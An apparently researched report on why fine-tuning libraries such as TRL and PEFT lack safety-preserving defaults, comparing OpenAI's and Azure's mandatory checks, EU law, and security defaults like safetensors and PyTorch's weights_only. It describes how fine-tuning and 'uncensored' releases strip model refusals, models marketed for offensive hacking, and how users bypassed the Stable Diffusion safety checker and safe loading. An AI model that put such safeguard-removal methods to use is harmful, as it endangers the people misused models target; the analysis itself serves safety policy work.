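A security analyst may want one of these models to write working attack code for testing a defence, and a novelist may want one to help create a convincing villain. Others object to a developer deciding what a program on their own computer will answer. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops software for removing safeguards, calls safety alignment "censorship" and told Stokel-Walker that the result is just an "answering machine".

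According to *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese report on the same story, Weidmann says most of the demand comes from legitimate research. Weidmann has an obvious interest in that view, and neither report gives figures to support it. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that unrestricted models help professionals investigate vulnerabilities, but calls them "a natural magnet for the bad guys". Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, thinks the benefits don't justify the risks, because nobody can control a model after its release. Andrew Arditi, whose research on refusals helped make such models possible, feels torn and would like ways of customizing a model that don't remove nearly all its limits.

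Stokel-Walker found that several of these models were marketed for offensive cybersecurity, including one whose makers claim to have tested it by generating ransomware. Hugging Face's content policy prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorized access or generate malicious code, and in early October the company took down a model advertised for offensive use. Similar models remained available, and Hugging Face didn't answer Stokel-Walker's questions about why they were treated differently. The prohibition depends on what a model is designed for, so it wouldn't cover a billing assistant that had lost its refusals by accident.

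A safety-preserving default would do little harm to people who want fewer refusals, as long as they could switch it off, and it might help some of them. All four of Han and Takahashi's Qwen fine-tunes refused more harmless requests than the original did, which probably none of their makers wanted. Distillation from the original model could limit both increases and decreases in refusals, but these users would have good reason to complain about a method that made the model stricter.

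### Coding agents as readers

Coding agents, which use a language model to write and run code for a user, are increasingly the readers of a library's documentation. In Hugging Face's *We Got Claude to Fine-Tune an Open Source LLM* (2025), the user asks for a fine-tuned model in one sentence. The agent checks the dataset's format, chooses a GPU, prepares the training script and shows the user the plan. Once the user approves, it submits the job and monitors it. In the example, the run takes about 20 minutes and costs about 30 cents, and the finished model goes to the hub automatically.

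Hugging Face recommends a short trial run to catch formatting errors and says that loss falls steadily in a healthy run. None of the steps tests whether the model refuses harmful requests. Readers who commented mostly asked about privacy, cost and the size of model they could train. One cited safety as a reason for businesses to want several stages of training.

The agent follows written instructions called a skill, which can refer it to the ordinary documentation. For example, a copy of Hugging Face's training skill on Smithery, a site that lists tools for agents, refers the agent to TRL's SFT and DPO guides. Axolotl installs documentation for coding agents with its library, and Unsloth's beginner guide ends with instructions for agents on querying the rest of the documentation. An agent that relied only on the introductory pages and TRL's SFT guide would find no reason to test a model's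 refusals.

Documentation has more influence now that agents can carry out its advice. Suppose TRL's guide advised asking an instruct model 20 harmful requests before and after training and showing the user both sets of answers. A person in a hurry might skip that, but an agent could do it on every run for very little money. The documented recipe would then work almost like a default, without any change to the trainer. Agents also make research code easier to use, since they can find Safe LoRA's repository and fit it into a training script far faster than most users could.

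Some agents may already do this without prompting, because the models behind them have probably learned about Qi and colleagues' finding from their training data. No one seems to have published how often they do. A simple experiment would be to give several agents the same billing dataset and request, add the sentence about refusals to the documentation for half of the runs, and count how many agents test the model in each half.

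The approval step is another place to tell users about safety loss. Hugging Face's sample plan lists the model, the dataset, the hardware, the expected time and cost, and where the result will go. According to Fireworks' *Agent Skills*, an agent using the company's skills for its training service also shows the settings and cost, then waits for approval. Including in the plan whether the agent will test refusals would inform people who never open the documentation.

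## Do hosted fine-tuning services check more than libraries do, and why?

OpenAI and Microsoft both test the models that customers fine-tune on their services and withhold any that fail. Customers can't switch these tests off, although they could switch off any check in an open library. The tests only look for damage after training, and the customer has to repair it, whereas Safe LoRA or added safety data might preserve the model's refusals.

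### One job on Microsoft Azure

Suppose the billing company tunes OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini on Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, instead of renting a GPU. The steps below come from two Microsoft documents, a 2025 version of *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* and the 2026 guide *Customize a model with fine-tuning*.

1. The company uploads its 2,000 support conversations, and Azure checks that the file has the right format.
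2. Azure scans the data for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm. If it finds such content above a set severity, the job fails before training starts.
3. Azure trains the model with LoRA. The company can change settings such as the learning rate, but Microsoft recommends the automatic values for a first run.
4. Azure simulates conversations with the finished model and measures how often its answers contain the same four kinds of harm. If the rate is too high, the company can't deploy the model.
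5. Once the company deploys the model, filters examine the prompts and the answers. Microsoft turns these filters on by default but lets customers configure them.

If a job fails at the second or fourth step, the customer gets a short message that names the kinds of harm. Microsoft's sample message for a failed model lists violence and self-harm and includes a request to review the training data and resubmit the job. Microsoft doesn't charge for a run that fails either check.

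The error message may not help much in finding the problem. *OpenAI Finetuning failed RAI checks, but moderation API didn't* (Cohen, October 2024) shows an error that named violence as the reason for rejecting a dataset but identified no lines. Cohen had already tried to clean the data with OpenAI's public moderation tool, which labels harmful text.

The data check would do little for the billing company, whose examples are all harmless. The model check is more useful because it tests the model after training. But its four categories don't include fraud or malware, so a model that had started to help with either might pass. It also applies a fixed threshold, which Microsoft doesn't disclose in the guide, rather than comparing the model with the original. Azure records only whether the customer may deploy the model, so a company whose model passed wouldn't learn if it had become less safe.

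### OpenAI's checks

OpenAI tests each finished model in 13 categories, according to its *Supervised fine-tuning*. Like Azure's, these include hate, harassment, self-harm, sexual content and violence. OpenAI also tests for "illicit" content, meaning advice on how to commit illegal acts, which is closer to the harmful instructions Qi and colleagues used. Each category has its own threshold, and OpenAI blocks the model if too many answers fail in any category. It tells the customer which categories failed and includes the results in the job's record. OpenAI still tells customers to run their own evaluations.

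A customer posted the log of one GPT-4.1-mini job on OpenAI's developer forum, under the title *Fine-tuning job fails after 3 retries during moderation eval refusals_v3*. OpenAI validated the files in seven seconds and trained the model in 47 minutes. It then began testing the model against its usage policies, and the test's name, refusals_v3, suggests it measures whether the model still refuses. The test stopped with an internal error after 11 minutes and again 30 minutes later. The job failed after the third attempt, although the log recorded no policy violation.

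OpenAI also screens the training file. According to the error message quoted in the forum post *Public Moderation API Passed, But Fine-Tuning File Still Rejected*, OpenAI rejected a user's file either for containing too many examples that violate its policies or for attempting to create outputs that do. The public moderation tool had flagged none of the examples, so OpenAI's internal screen seems to be stricter or to look for other things.

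Customers also can't hold the test constant. Another forum user reports in *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals* that a dataset that had once produced a passing model later produced a failing one, with the same settings and random seed. A reply says that OpenAI had rolled out an update to prevent this. Someone who trains with a library can stay on an old version until they trust a new one, but a customer of a hosted service has to use whichever test the company is currently running.

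After deployment, OpenAI can act against the customer as well as the model. For GPT-5 and later models, it sorts requests by risk, according to OpenAI's *Safety checks*. An organisation that repeatedly sends high-risk requests gets errors and a warning email, and it loses access if it continues for long enough, usually seven days. OpenAI can also block one of the organisation's users if the organisation attaches a user identifier to each request. The models open to supervised fine-tuning belong to the older GPT-4.1 family, so this process may not cover them, though OpenAI says it runs safety checks on all fine-tuned models.

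*Fundamental limitations in defending LLM finetuning APIs* (Davies, Winsor and colleagues, UK AI Security Institute, 2025) shows that checks like these have limits against deliberate misuse.

| | OpenAI | Azure, with an OpenAI model | TRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening of training data | Mandatory | Mandatory, four categories | None found |
| Safety test of the finished model | Mandatory, 13 categories | Mandatory, four categories | None found; the user can plug in a test |
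| Result of a failed test | No deployment | No deployment, no charge | Up to the user |
| Checks during use | Request monitoring from GPT-5 onward | Filters on by default | None; the user runs the model elsewhere |
| Who holds the trained weights | OpenAI | Microsoft | The user |

The table leaves out Google, Amazon Bedrock, Together AI and Thinking Machines' Tinker. It therefore can't show whether mandatory checks are normal in the industry, or how many of those four services still accept new fine-tuning customers.

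### The checked services are closing to new customers

The billing company couldn't start a fine-tuning job at OpenAI today. OpenAI closed fine-tuning on May 7, 2026 to organisations that had never used it, and on July 2 to those that hadn't recently run a fine-tuned model. The remaining customers can start new jobs until January 6, 2027. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini shut down eight days later, along with every fine-tuned version of them.

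OpenAI's stated reason is a reduced need for fine-tuning, not safety. It told developers in an email that its newer models follow instructions much better and that prompting them is now cheaper and faster, so it sees "fewer use cases that require fine-tuning". The email is quoted by Tessl, a company that sells tools for working with coding agents.

Azure is ending fine-tuning of the same models more slowly. Under Microsoft's schedule as of June 2026, new customers could train GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini until October 1, GPT-4.1 until October 14 and the reasoning model o4-mini until October 16. Existing customers can continue until at least April 2027. Reinforcement fine-tuning of GPT-5 became generally available in May, but Microsoft restricts who can use it. Unless the schedule has changed, the easiest option left for a new Azure customer is an open-weight model. In May the guide listed four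 as public previews: Ministral-3B, Qwen-32B, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b.

Companies that would once have fine-tuned a GPT model may therefore fine-tune an open-weight model instead, possibly with a library such as TRL. If they do, the finished model will no longer go through a mandatory test.

### Why can a service check when a library doesn't?

Receiving the customer's data only partly explains why hosted services check more than libraries do. TRL also reads every training example, and its maintainers could add a classifier that ran on the user's machine, but they wouldn't see the results and couldn't enforce them.

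Control of the weights matters more. Microsoft can enforce a decision not to deploy a model tuned through Azure's serverless option, which runs on Microsoft's machines, because the customer can't download the model. With TRL, the weights are on the user's disk before a final test could start, so a library can at most warn the user or decline to upload the model to the hub.

The same control lets Microsoft keep a check that some legitimate customers dislike. Ayala (2025), in *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI*, describes an organisation that needed violent examples to train a classifier. Azure rejected the data for violence, even though Microsoft had already approved the organisation to change the filters on deployed models. The training checks use fixed thresholds separate from the customer's filter settings. If TRL imposed such a rule, people building content-moderation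 tools would be among the first to publish a copy without it.

Cost is a weaker explanation. The 50-second refusal check sketched earlier for TRL would use roughly 4 cents of GPU time. The larger expense is the fixed cost of writing the prompts, choosing a grader, setting the thresholds and maintaining the check. A service can spread that cost over its customers, but so could a popular library. *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (davevoutila, 2026) reports that Microsoft has "hundreds of customers" using fine-tuned versions of those two models. TRL's users have published more than 130,000 models on the hub, so a test built for TRL could cost far less per user.

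Unlike a hosted service, TRL doesn't collect a payment from each user. Microsoft's serverless prices start at $1.70 per million input tokens. At that rate, the example run of 1,000 steps, which processes about 8.2 million tokens, would cost about $14, and a 4-cent test would be 0.3% of the bill. That price may not apply to a model of the same size, but the test would still be a small share of the bill at a much lower price. Hugging Face earns nothing directly when someone runs TRL on a rented GPU, so any time its maintainers spend on a safety test is taken from work on features that users have asked for.

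OpenAI and Microsoft are also responsible for what their services produce. If a customer's model gives instructions for making a weapon, the output comes from their machines, and in OpenAI's case from a model that carries its name. TRL and PEFT are released under the Apache 2.0 licence, which disclaims warranties and most liability, and the harmful output would come from a computer that Hugging Face does not run. In these guides, OpenAI refers to areas where outputs could cause harm, and Microsoft to its internal Responsible AI Standard. Neither gives liability as its reason, so fear of lawsuits or bad publicity is only an inference, though a reasonable one for companies of this kind.

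### Open-weight models on a hosted service

Comparing models on Azure partly tests these explanations, because Azure hosts both open-weight and proprietary models. When a customer tunes Llama instead of GPT-4o through the serverless option, Microsoft still receives the data, runs the training and charges for it. If hosting alone led to safety checks, both models should get the same ones.

The documented checks vary by model. Microsoft's description of the safety evaluation names only GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4. The 2026 guide mentions safety evaluations in connection with pausing a job, which only OpenAI models allow. This is weak evidence, because the description dates from 2025 and Microsoft may run the same tests on Llama and Qwen without saying so, but it suggests that checks depend on the model's owner and reputation as well as on where the training happens.

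If the aim is to stop deliberate misuse, there is good reason to treat GPT and Llama models differently. People can get a GPT model without refusals only through OpenAI or Microsoft, so a check there closes off one of very few routes. Blocking someone from making a Llama model without refusals on Azure achieves little, because they can train one at home or download an "uncensored" version from the hub.

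That reasoning doesn't apply to accidents. The billing company would benefit just as much from learning that its Llama model had lost its refusals, and it wouldn't switch services to remove them. A service designed mainly to protect customers from accidental damage would test both kinds of model and show customers the scores from before and after training. The fixed thresholds, the pass-or-fail verdict and the focus on OpenAI models all fit a policy aimed at misuse better than one aimed at accidents.

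Azure also has a managed-compute option, in which customers supply their own virtual machines. They get a wider range of models and more control over training, but no OpenAI models. Technically, this is close to running TRL on a rented GPU.

Together AI and Tinker would provide a stronger test of whether control of the weights explains why hosted services check more. Both let customers train open-weight models and download the results, so refusing to host a finished model would do little to stop its use. Tinker also leaves the training loop to the customer, whose own program sends batches of data to the service and decides when to update the weights or take a sample. The service may never know which version the customer considers finished. If such services screen data and test models as strictly as OpenAI does, control of the weights must matter less than it appears to. If they rely mainly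 on terms of use and customer vetting, that would support the explanation.

### What EU law asks of someone who modifies a model

Law could give library users and maintainers a reason to check even without the control a hosted service has. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has placed duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, meaning those who develop a broadly capable model and put it on the market. They must keep technical documentation, inform companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the documentation and information duties unless the model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of models trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations. Providers of systemic-risk models must also evaluate them and reduce serious risks.

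Someone who fine-tunes a model can become a provider too. In guidelines from July 2025, the European Commission says that this happens when the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indication, it uses the amount of computation:

$$C_{\text{modification}} > \tfrac{1}{3}\,C_{\text{original}}$$

If the modifier doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the Commission substitutes $10^{23}$ operations for an ordinary general-purpose model and $10^{25}$ for one with systemic risk. The table compares the billing company's 17-minute run, which takes about $2.6\times10^{17}$ operations, with each threshold, using the earlier assumptions about speed and price. The first row assumes that the developer trained the original model on 15 trillion tokens, at six operations per parameter per token.

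| Original model | Threshold for the modifier | Number of billing-company runs | GPU cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | $2.4\times10^{23}$ | about 920,000 | about $770,000 |
| Ordinary model, computation unknown | $3.3\times10^{22}$ | about 130,000 | about $107,000 |
| Systemic-risk model, computation unknown | $3.3\times10^{24}$ | about 13 million | about $10.7 million |

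A typical fine-tuner is therefore far below the threshold. The measure is also a poor proxy for lost refusals, because Qi and colleagues weakened refusals with very little training. A modifier who crossed the threshold for an ordinary model would need documentation, a copyright policy and a data summary covering the modification. None of these duties requires testing whether the model still refuses harmful requests.

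How the company uses the model could also create other duties. For example, if it turned the billing assistant into a tool for screening job applicants, it could become the provider of a high-risk AI system, with far heavier obligations. Those obligations depend on the system's purpose and would apply whether or not the company had fine-tuned anything.

Maintaining TRL or PEFT doesn't trigger the Act's duties for models, because a training library isn't a model. The Act does require suppliers of tools and components for high-risk systems to agree in writing with the system's provider on what information and help they will give, but it exempts free and open-source tools and components other than general-purpose models. Hugging Face could still have duties for models it trains and releases.

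The Act probably didn't prompt the hosted services' checks either. Cohen's post shows that Azure was rejecting training data by October 2024, about ten months before the Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect. Microsoft might have been preparing for those duties, but concern about misuse is a simpler explanation.

Product liability may matter more in future. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and covers products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. People claiming for injury and some other losses must prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but they don't have to prove negligence. The directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, which would normally include a volunteer's training library. It is less clear whether the exclusion covers a library maintained by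 a company's paid staff. A business that sells a product built on a fine-tuned model has much more reason to worry than the maintainers of either kind of library.

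## What do changes to security defaults in other software show?

In January 2025, PyTorch, the library that TRL and PEFT run on, changed its default for opening model files to protect the machine that opens them, although the change broke many existing programs. The new default doesn't affect whether a model refuses requests, but it shows how maintainers in this toolchain can turn a protective option into a default.

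### Why opening a model file can run code

PyTorch users have traditionally saved models with pickle, Python's built-in format for storing objects. A pickle file is a list of instructions that Python runs in order, keeping intermediate results on a stack. Some instructions put a number or text on the stack. Others import a function by name or call it with values from the stack. An ordinary model file uses these instructions to rebuild the model's tensors (its arrays of numbers).

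The pickle format doesn't limit which functions a file can call. An attacker can write a file that imports Python's function for running system commands and passes it a command to copy the user's passwords. The command runs while the file loads, before the program uses any weights. The model can then load and work normally, so the user may notice nothing. The billing company takes this risk whenever it opens a pickled model or adapter from a stranger.

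Such attacks have happened. In *BC-Breaking Change*, the forum post that announced PyTorch's new default, mikaylagawarecki cites an intern at ByteDance who attacked the company's training cluster partly by hiding code in saved models.

Hugging Face created the safetensors format to remove the danger. A safetensors file begins with a header of at most 100 megabytes that lists each tensor's name, type, shape and position. The rest is raw numbers. The file contains no instructions, so loading it can't make the program call a function.

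The format is also faster. According to Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026), a program can map tensors directly from disk without making an extra copy, and can read one tensor without loading the whole file.

### How safetensors became PEFT's default

In July 2023, the current release of PEFT couldn't read safetensors files, but Petals, a system for running large models across many people's computers, accepted adapters only in that format. So in *Add safetensor version* (artek0chumak), a Petals contributor asked the owner of a popular adapter to publish a second copy in safetensors, and left the pickle file in place for PEFT users. The owner merged the change.

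By then, an outside security audit had found no critical flaw in the format that would let a file run code, according to EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default*. The audit did find missing checks that allowed polyglot files, which are valid in more than one format, and the developers fixed the problem. EleutherAI, Hugging Face and Stability AI planned to make safetensors their default.

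PEFT switched its default format for saving adapters to safetensors in late 2023, with pull request 1088. The change is one line in a list of more than 40 in Hugging Face's changelog. PEFT could still read the old format, so existing adapters kept working, and the new files held exactly the same weights. By contrast, a method that preserves refusals changes the trained model.

Hugging Face also converted models that other people had already published, using a tool that opened pull requests on their repositories. The message in these pull requests described the new file as equivalent but safe and said it would "load much faster". One of these messages, Hugging Face's *Adding `safetensors` variant of this model*, was posted on a repository that held an adapter. It told the owner to "feel free to ignore this PR" and said that the demo on the model's page would use the converted file even if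 the owner did not merge the pull request.

Casey, Damian and colleagues (2025) found in *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* that most owners ignored the requests, but automated conversion still accounted for many of the adoptions they recorded. The format could spread without model owners caring much about security because Hugging Face did the conversion for them.

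A default for new files does little about the old pickle files that people still use. *PickleBall* (2025) found that 21% of models in hub repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads were available only as pickle files. These models included 29 of the 100 most downloaded and together had more than 400 million downloads a month.

### How PyTorch changed `torch.load`

To make those existing files safer to open, PyTorch 1.13 added an optional `weights_only` argument to `torch.load`, the function that opens them. When the argument is true, PyTorch reads the pickle instructions with its own restricted reader, which imports nothing and calls only functions on an approved list. The original list, shown in PyTorch's *Add `weights_only` option to `torch.load` (#86812)*, was short and covered basic Python types such as numbers, text and lists, plus PyTorch's own tensor types.

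| Date | Version | Change |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | 1.13 | `weights_only` arrives as an opt-in setting |
| July 2024 | 2.4 | PyTorch warns that the default will change |
| January 2025 | 2.6 | `weights_only=True` becomes the default |
| July 2026 | 2.13 | `torch.load` can also read safetensors files |

The option took 27 months to become the default, and users had about six months of warnings. In its post on version 2.6, PyTorch (2025) called the switch "an important security improvement" and acknowledged that it broke compatibility.

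Files that held only a model's weights generally still loaded, but those that stored a whole model object, or data from other libraries such as NumPy, could fail. Checkpoints, which programs save during training so they can resume later, could also fail because they often hold the optimizer's state and other settings alongside the weights.

Sometimes the new default blocked a safe file. In *Exception when calling fit()*, RS describes trying NeuralProphet, a forecasting library that saved a checkpoint during training and then couldn't reopen it. RS added the rejected types to the approved list one at a time, but kept finding more and switched to other libraries.

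PyTorch's error message gives two ways around a loading failure. The first is to set `weights_only` to false, which, according to the message, "will likely succeed" but can let the file run any code. The second is to approve the particular types the file needs. The speech transcription tool whisper-smith uses the second method, approving the classes needed for one trusted model before loading that model, according to its *Troubleshooting* page.

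Other developers restored the old behaviour with one argument. gimdonghui (2025), in *Fix*, patched the speech library Coqui TTS by adding `weights_only=False` to two lines. A version of Ultralytics' object-detection software that sunsmarterjieleaf posted on Hugging Face wraps `torch.load` in a function that sets the argument to false whenever the caller leaves it out. The wrapper's stated purpose is to avoid PyTorch's warnings, so in this case the warning led developers to lock in the behaviour it warned about. Programs that used the wrapper therefore didn't benefit when PyTorch later changed its default.

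PyTorch also provides two environment variables that let users change the behaviour without editing code. One forces the safe mode everywhere, even where a developer has set the argument to false. The other restores the old default, but PyTorch's *Serialization semantics* (2026) says that it affects only calls that leave the argument unset. Users therefore can't use it to turn off safe loading where a developer has explicitly asked for it.

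PEFT's developers had done this before the switch. PEFT 0.13.0 added a wrapper that set `weights_only=True` when loading adapters still in the old format. The code later added to prepare LoRA-GA and CorDA adapters didn't use this wrapper, as the security company Corgea points out. According to Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-71281* (2026), that code called `torch.load` directly on cached data, so a malicious cache file could run code in PEFT versions up to 0.19.1. PyTorch's own default should limit the damage for users on version 2.6 or later, where a call without the argument uses the safe mode, but it doesn't protect users on older versions.

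GitLab's *CVE-2026-31221* (2026) describes a similar gap in PyTorch Lightning, a training library. In versions up to 2.6.0, the library's checkpoint loader didn't turn on the safe mode. A protective default in one piece of software therefore doesn't guarantee that all the software built on it will be safe.

### Flaws in the safer mode

In April 2025, OSV's vulnerability notice *PyTorch* (2025) disclosed that a malicious file could run code even when loaded with `weights_only=True`. The flaw affected every version up to 2.5.1. PyTorch had already fixed it in 2.6.0, the release that made that mode the default, so those at risk included users who had chosen the safe mode early and not upgraded.

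One user who couldn't upgrade from PyTorch 2.1.2 tried to make `torch.load` safer by copying ten of PyTorch's changes into that version, and ran into a series of errors. A reply in *Fix to make torch.load safer in Pytorch v2.1.2* said that such an old version probably wasn't worth repairing, and that the flaw mattered only to people who loaded untrusted models, which nobody should do. Avoiding untrusted models is hard for anyone who fine-tunes models from a public hub.

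A second flaw let a malicious file corrupt the computer's memory and possibly run code, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-24747 Detail*. PyTorch fixed the flaw in version 2.10.0, but its documentation still warns that the mode can't stop a file from crashing the program and may not prevent all memory corruption.

PyTorch kept `weights_only` on by default after both flaws. This is useful evidence on whether a protective default has to be nearly perfect, but the comparison with refusals is limited. If someone bypasses `weights_only`, the maintainers can fix the error for everyone and keep the malicious file as a permanent test, whereas there may be no error in the code to fix when Safe LoRA makes a model less safe on one task.

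### Has PyTorch adopted safetensors?

PyTorch can now read safetensors files without another library, but it doesn't write the format by default. PyTorch 2.8 added safetensors support to its tools for saving models spread over many machines. In April 2026, Hugging Face transferred the safetensors project to the PyTorch Foundation and said it was working with PyTorch's developers to bring the format into the core library. Three months later, PyTorch 2.13 let `torch.load` open safetensors files directly. PyTorch labels this feature "API Unstable", so the details may change.

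In the PyTorch 2.13 documentation, `torch.save` still uses pickle by default. The Linux Foundation's *PyTorch Foundation Announces Safetensors as Newest Contributed Project* quotes the safetensors maintainers as wanting "a safe serialization format everywhere by default". Changing `torch.save` would be the obvious next step, but it would be harder than changing PEFT because people use `torch.save` for all kinds of Python objects and safetensors stores only tensors.

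In September, PyTorch 2.14 made the restricted reader available for Python objects that machines send one another during distributed training, as well as for files (PyTorch, 2026).

### A default that polices images

Hugging Face's image-generation library, Diffusers, has shipped with a default that limits what a model can produce. When Stability AI released Stable Diffusion to the public in August 2022, the Diffusers version included a safety checker that examined every finished image and replaced any it classified as sexual with a black one.

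The checker uses CLIP, a model that turns images and text into vectors (lists of numbers) that can be compared. It compares the image's vector $v$ with 17 stored vectors $c_i$, each representing an unwanted concept, and blocks the image if for any of them

$$\cos(v, c_i) - t_i + \delta > 0$$

where $t_i$ is that concept's threshold. The adjustment $\delta$ is normally zero. It rises to 0.01 if the image also resembles one of three "special care" concepts, which makes the checker slightly stricter.

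Running the checker takes very little time. CLIP's image model has about 304 million parameters and processes 257 pieces of the image, so one check takes roughly $2 \times 304\text{ million} \times 257 \approx 1.6 \times 10^{11}$ operations. Generating an image in 50 steps takes about $7 \times 10^{13}$, so the check adds around 0.2%. However, keeping the checker loaded adds nearly 30% to the memory used for weights, because the rest of Stable Diffusion has only a little over a billion parameters. This matters on a small graphics card.

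Users had a more obvious reason to remove the safety checker, because a false alarm turned a harmless picture into a black square. At first they replaced it with a one-line function that approved everything. Diffusers then let them pass `safety_checker=None`, which prints a warning that strongly recommends keeping the checker on in anything open to the public.

The checker also ignored violence and gore, and users could get around it for sexual content. Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022) found this in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*. They had to work out which concepts the checker covered, since Stability AI had published only the concepts' vectors.

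This default faded as users moved to newer models, without Hugging Face having to remove it. In the 2025 Diffusers code, the original Stable Diffusion pipeline still loads the checker if the model's files include one. But the pipelines for later models, including Stable Diffusion XL (2023), Stable Diffusion 3 and Flux (both 2024), have no checker. Stable Diffusion XL's pipeline can add an invisible watermark, which helps people identify a generated image but doesn't block anything.

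NVIDIA's Cosmos models, which generate video, are an exception. Their Diffusers pipelines require a safety checker and stop with an error that cites NVIDIA's licence if the user removes it. Under that licence, anyone who disables a guardrail without a suitable replacement loses the right to use the model. A company that wants to comply therefore has a reason to leave the checker on, and that reason comes from NVIDIA rather than Diffusers.

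### Certificate checking in Python

Until late 2014, Python's standard library didn't check a website's identity when it opened an encrypted connection. A website proves its identity with a certificate signed by a recognised authority. Python accepted any certificate, so an attacker on the same network could pose as the user's bank and read the traffic.

Python's documentation warned about this, but many developers missed or ignored the warning. In August 2014, Alex Gaynor proposed in PEP 476 that Python check certificates by default, and he listed security flaws in several applications that had relied on the old behaviour. Python's developers accepted the proposal for version 2.7.9, released that December, and for 3.4.3, released in February 2015. Python 2.7 was supposed to receive only fixes by then, so they made an exception to their usual rule against breaking existing programs.

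The change broke connections to servers with expired certificates and to many internal company servers with self-signed ones. PEP 476 argued that these connections had already been failing silently. A developer could turn off certificate checking for a single connection or, with one line, for a whole program. That line became a common answer on programming forums to questions about certificate errors.

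Some users got certificate checking by default much later. PEP 493 gave companies that distribute Python 2.7 a way to phase it in, and Red Hat left it off by default in Enterprise Linux 7 until version 7.4, in 2017. The default has lasted for more than a decade, but Python doesn't collect usage data, so there is no reliable figure for how many programs check certificates today or have turned the check off.

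### Encrypted connections in browsers

The move from unencrypted HTTP to encrypted HTTPS is much better documented. Google reports that 30% to 45% of page loads in Chrome were encrypted in 2015, depending on the user's operating system, and 95% to 99% by about 2020. Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit that issues certificates, reports a lower share for Firefox, at 58% in June 2017 and 81% in February 2020.

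Website owners had to do the work of switching to HTTPS, while their visitors received most of the protection. An owner had to obtain a certificate, install it, renew it and fix any pages that loaded images or advertisements over unencrypted connections. Let's Encrypt removed much of that burden when it opened to the public in December 2015, offering free certificates that software could install and renew automatically.

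Browser makers then gave website owners reasons to encrypt their sites. In January 2017, Chrome began labeling unencrypted pages "Not secure" if they asked for passwords or card numbers, and in July 2018 it extended the label to all unencrypted pages. Browsers also made some features, such as location access and the faster HTTP/2 protocol, available only over encrypted connections.

Chrome blocked very little during this period, and HTTPS became its default only gradually. In April 2021, Chrome began trying HTTPS first when a user typed an address without specifying HTTP or HTTPS. In October 2025, Google announced that Chrome would start asking permission before opening an unencrypted public site in version 154, planned for October 2026. By then, few pages were left that the change would disrupt.

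### Comparing the cases

The last row of the table shows where methods for preserving refusals stand on the same five points.

| Default | Who is harmed without it | Is success easy to test? | What breaks | Other benefits | Who can impose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safetensors | Whoever opens the file | Yes | Tools that can't read the format | Faster loading | Hugging Face, through its hub and libraries |
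| `weights_only=True` | Whoever opens the file | Yes, for known attacks | Files with unapproved types | None | PyTorch's maintainers |
| Diffusers safety checker | Viewers, and people shown in images | No | Harmless images turn black | None | Hugging Face or the model's developer |
| Python certificate checks | The program's users | Yes | Servers with invalid or private certificates | None | Python's developers |
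| Browser encryption | A site's visitors | Yes | Older sites and embedded content | HTTP/2 and other features | A few browser makers |
| Refusal-preserving method | Often other people | No | Some task accuracy or harmless answers | Possibly less forgetting | Maintainers of TRL and PEFT |

The defaults that lasted were easier to test than the one that faded. Whenever developers change a program's code, they can check in seconds whether it still rejects a forged certificate. The Diffusers checker had no such test, because people disagree about which images it should block, and any threshold wrongly blocks some images and wrongly allows others. Refusal-preserving methods are hard to test for the same reasons, and differences between training runs add to the difficulty.

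Speed and other benefits helped safetensors and HTTPS spread, but a default can succeed without such benefits. `weights_only=True` and Python's certificate checks offered users only security, and both broke working programs. Maintainers accepted that because the harm was severe and they could show exactly how it happened. So the lack of an extra benefit can't fully explain why TRL has no safety-preserving default, though it may still affect which method is most likely to be adopted. A method that also kept a model from forgetting general knowledge, as CorDA tries to, would give users a reason besides safety to leave it on.

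A change that breaks things can still become a default, but how it breaks them matters. A program that rejects a file or a certificate stops with an error, so the user knows what happened and can decide whether to override it. A refusal-preserving method that lowers accuracy by two points gives no error, so the user may blame the data or the learning rate and never connect the drop with the default. In this respect, a refusal check that prints a warning is much closer to the successful cases than a method that alters training.

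Hugging Face controls more of its ecosystem than most of the organisations in the table, and it used both its libraries and its hub to spread safetensors. It could also test refusals in fine-tuned models on the hub and show the results on the models' pages, much as Chrome labels sites "Not secure". The test would take far more computation than reading a web address, and a misleading score could damage a model's reputation. But it would cover models from every library, including libraries whose maintainers never add a check.

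These cases can't show which of the five points matters most, because there are only five defaults, they differ in several ways at once, and four are well known partly because they succeeded. Maintainers have probably abandoned many other protective defaults of which little record remains. The Diffusers checker deserves extra weight because it isn't known for succeeding and is the only one that limits what a model produces.

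### Where the analogy fails

A safe file format protects the person who chooses it, while refusals often protect somebody else. If the billing company loads a malicious file, its own passwords are stolen. If its assistant gives a stranger working malware, most of the harm falls on whoever the stranger attacks, though the company risks embarrassment and perhaps a lawsuit. The company therefore has less reason to put up with inconvenience for the sake of refusals, and TRL's maintainers are less likely to hear from the people who would benefit.

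HTTPS spread as a default even though website owners did the work and their visitors were the main ones protected. Browser makers compete for those visitors, so Chrome had a reason to put pressure on website owners on their behalf. But the victims of a misused model usually aren't customers of Hugging Face or of the company that trained it. A hosted service or a model's developer can still act on their behalf, as NVIDIA does through the Cosmos licence, if it is worried about its reputation.

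Users' intentions also differ. Almost nobody wants a downloaded file to run hidden commands on their computer, so people who turned off `weights_only` mostly did it to open a file they trusted. But some people who fine-tune a model want to remove the model's refusals.

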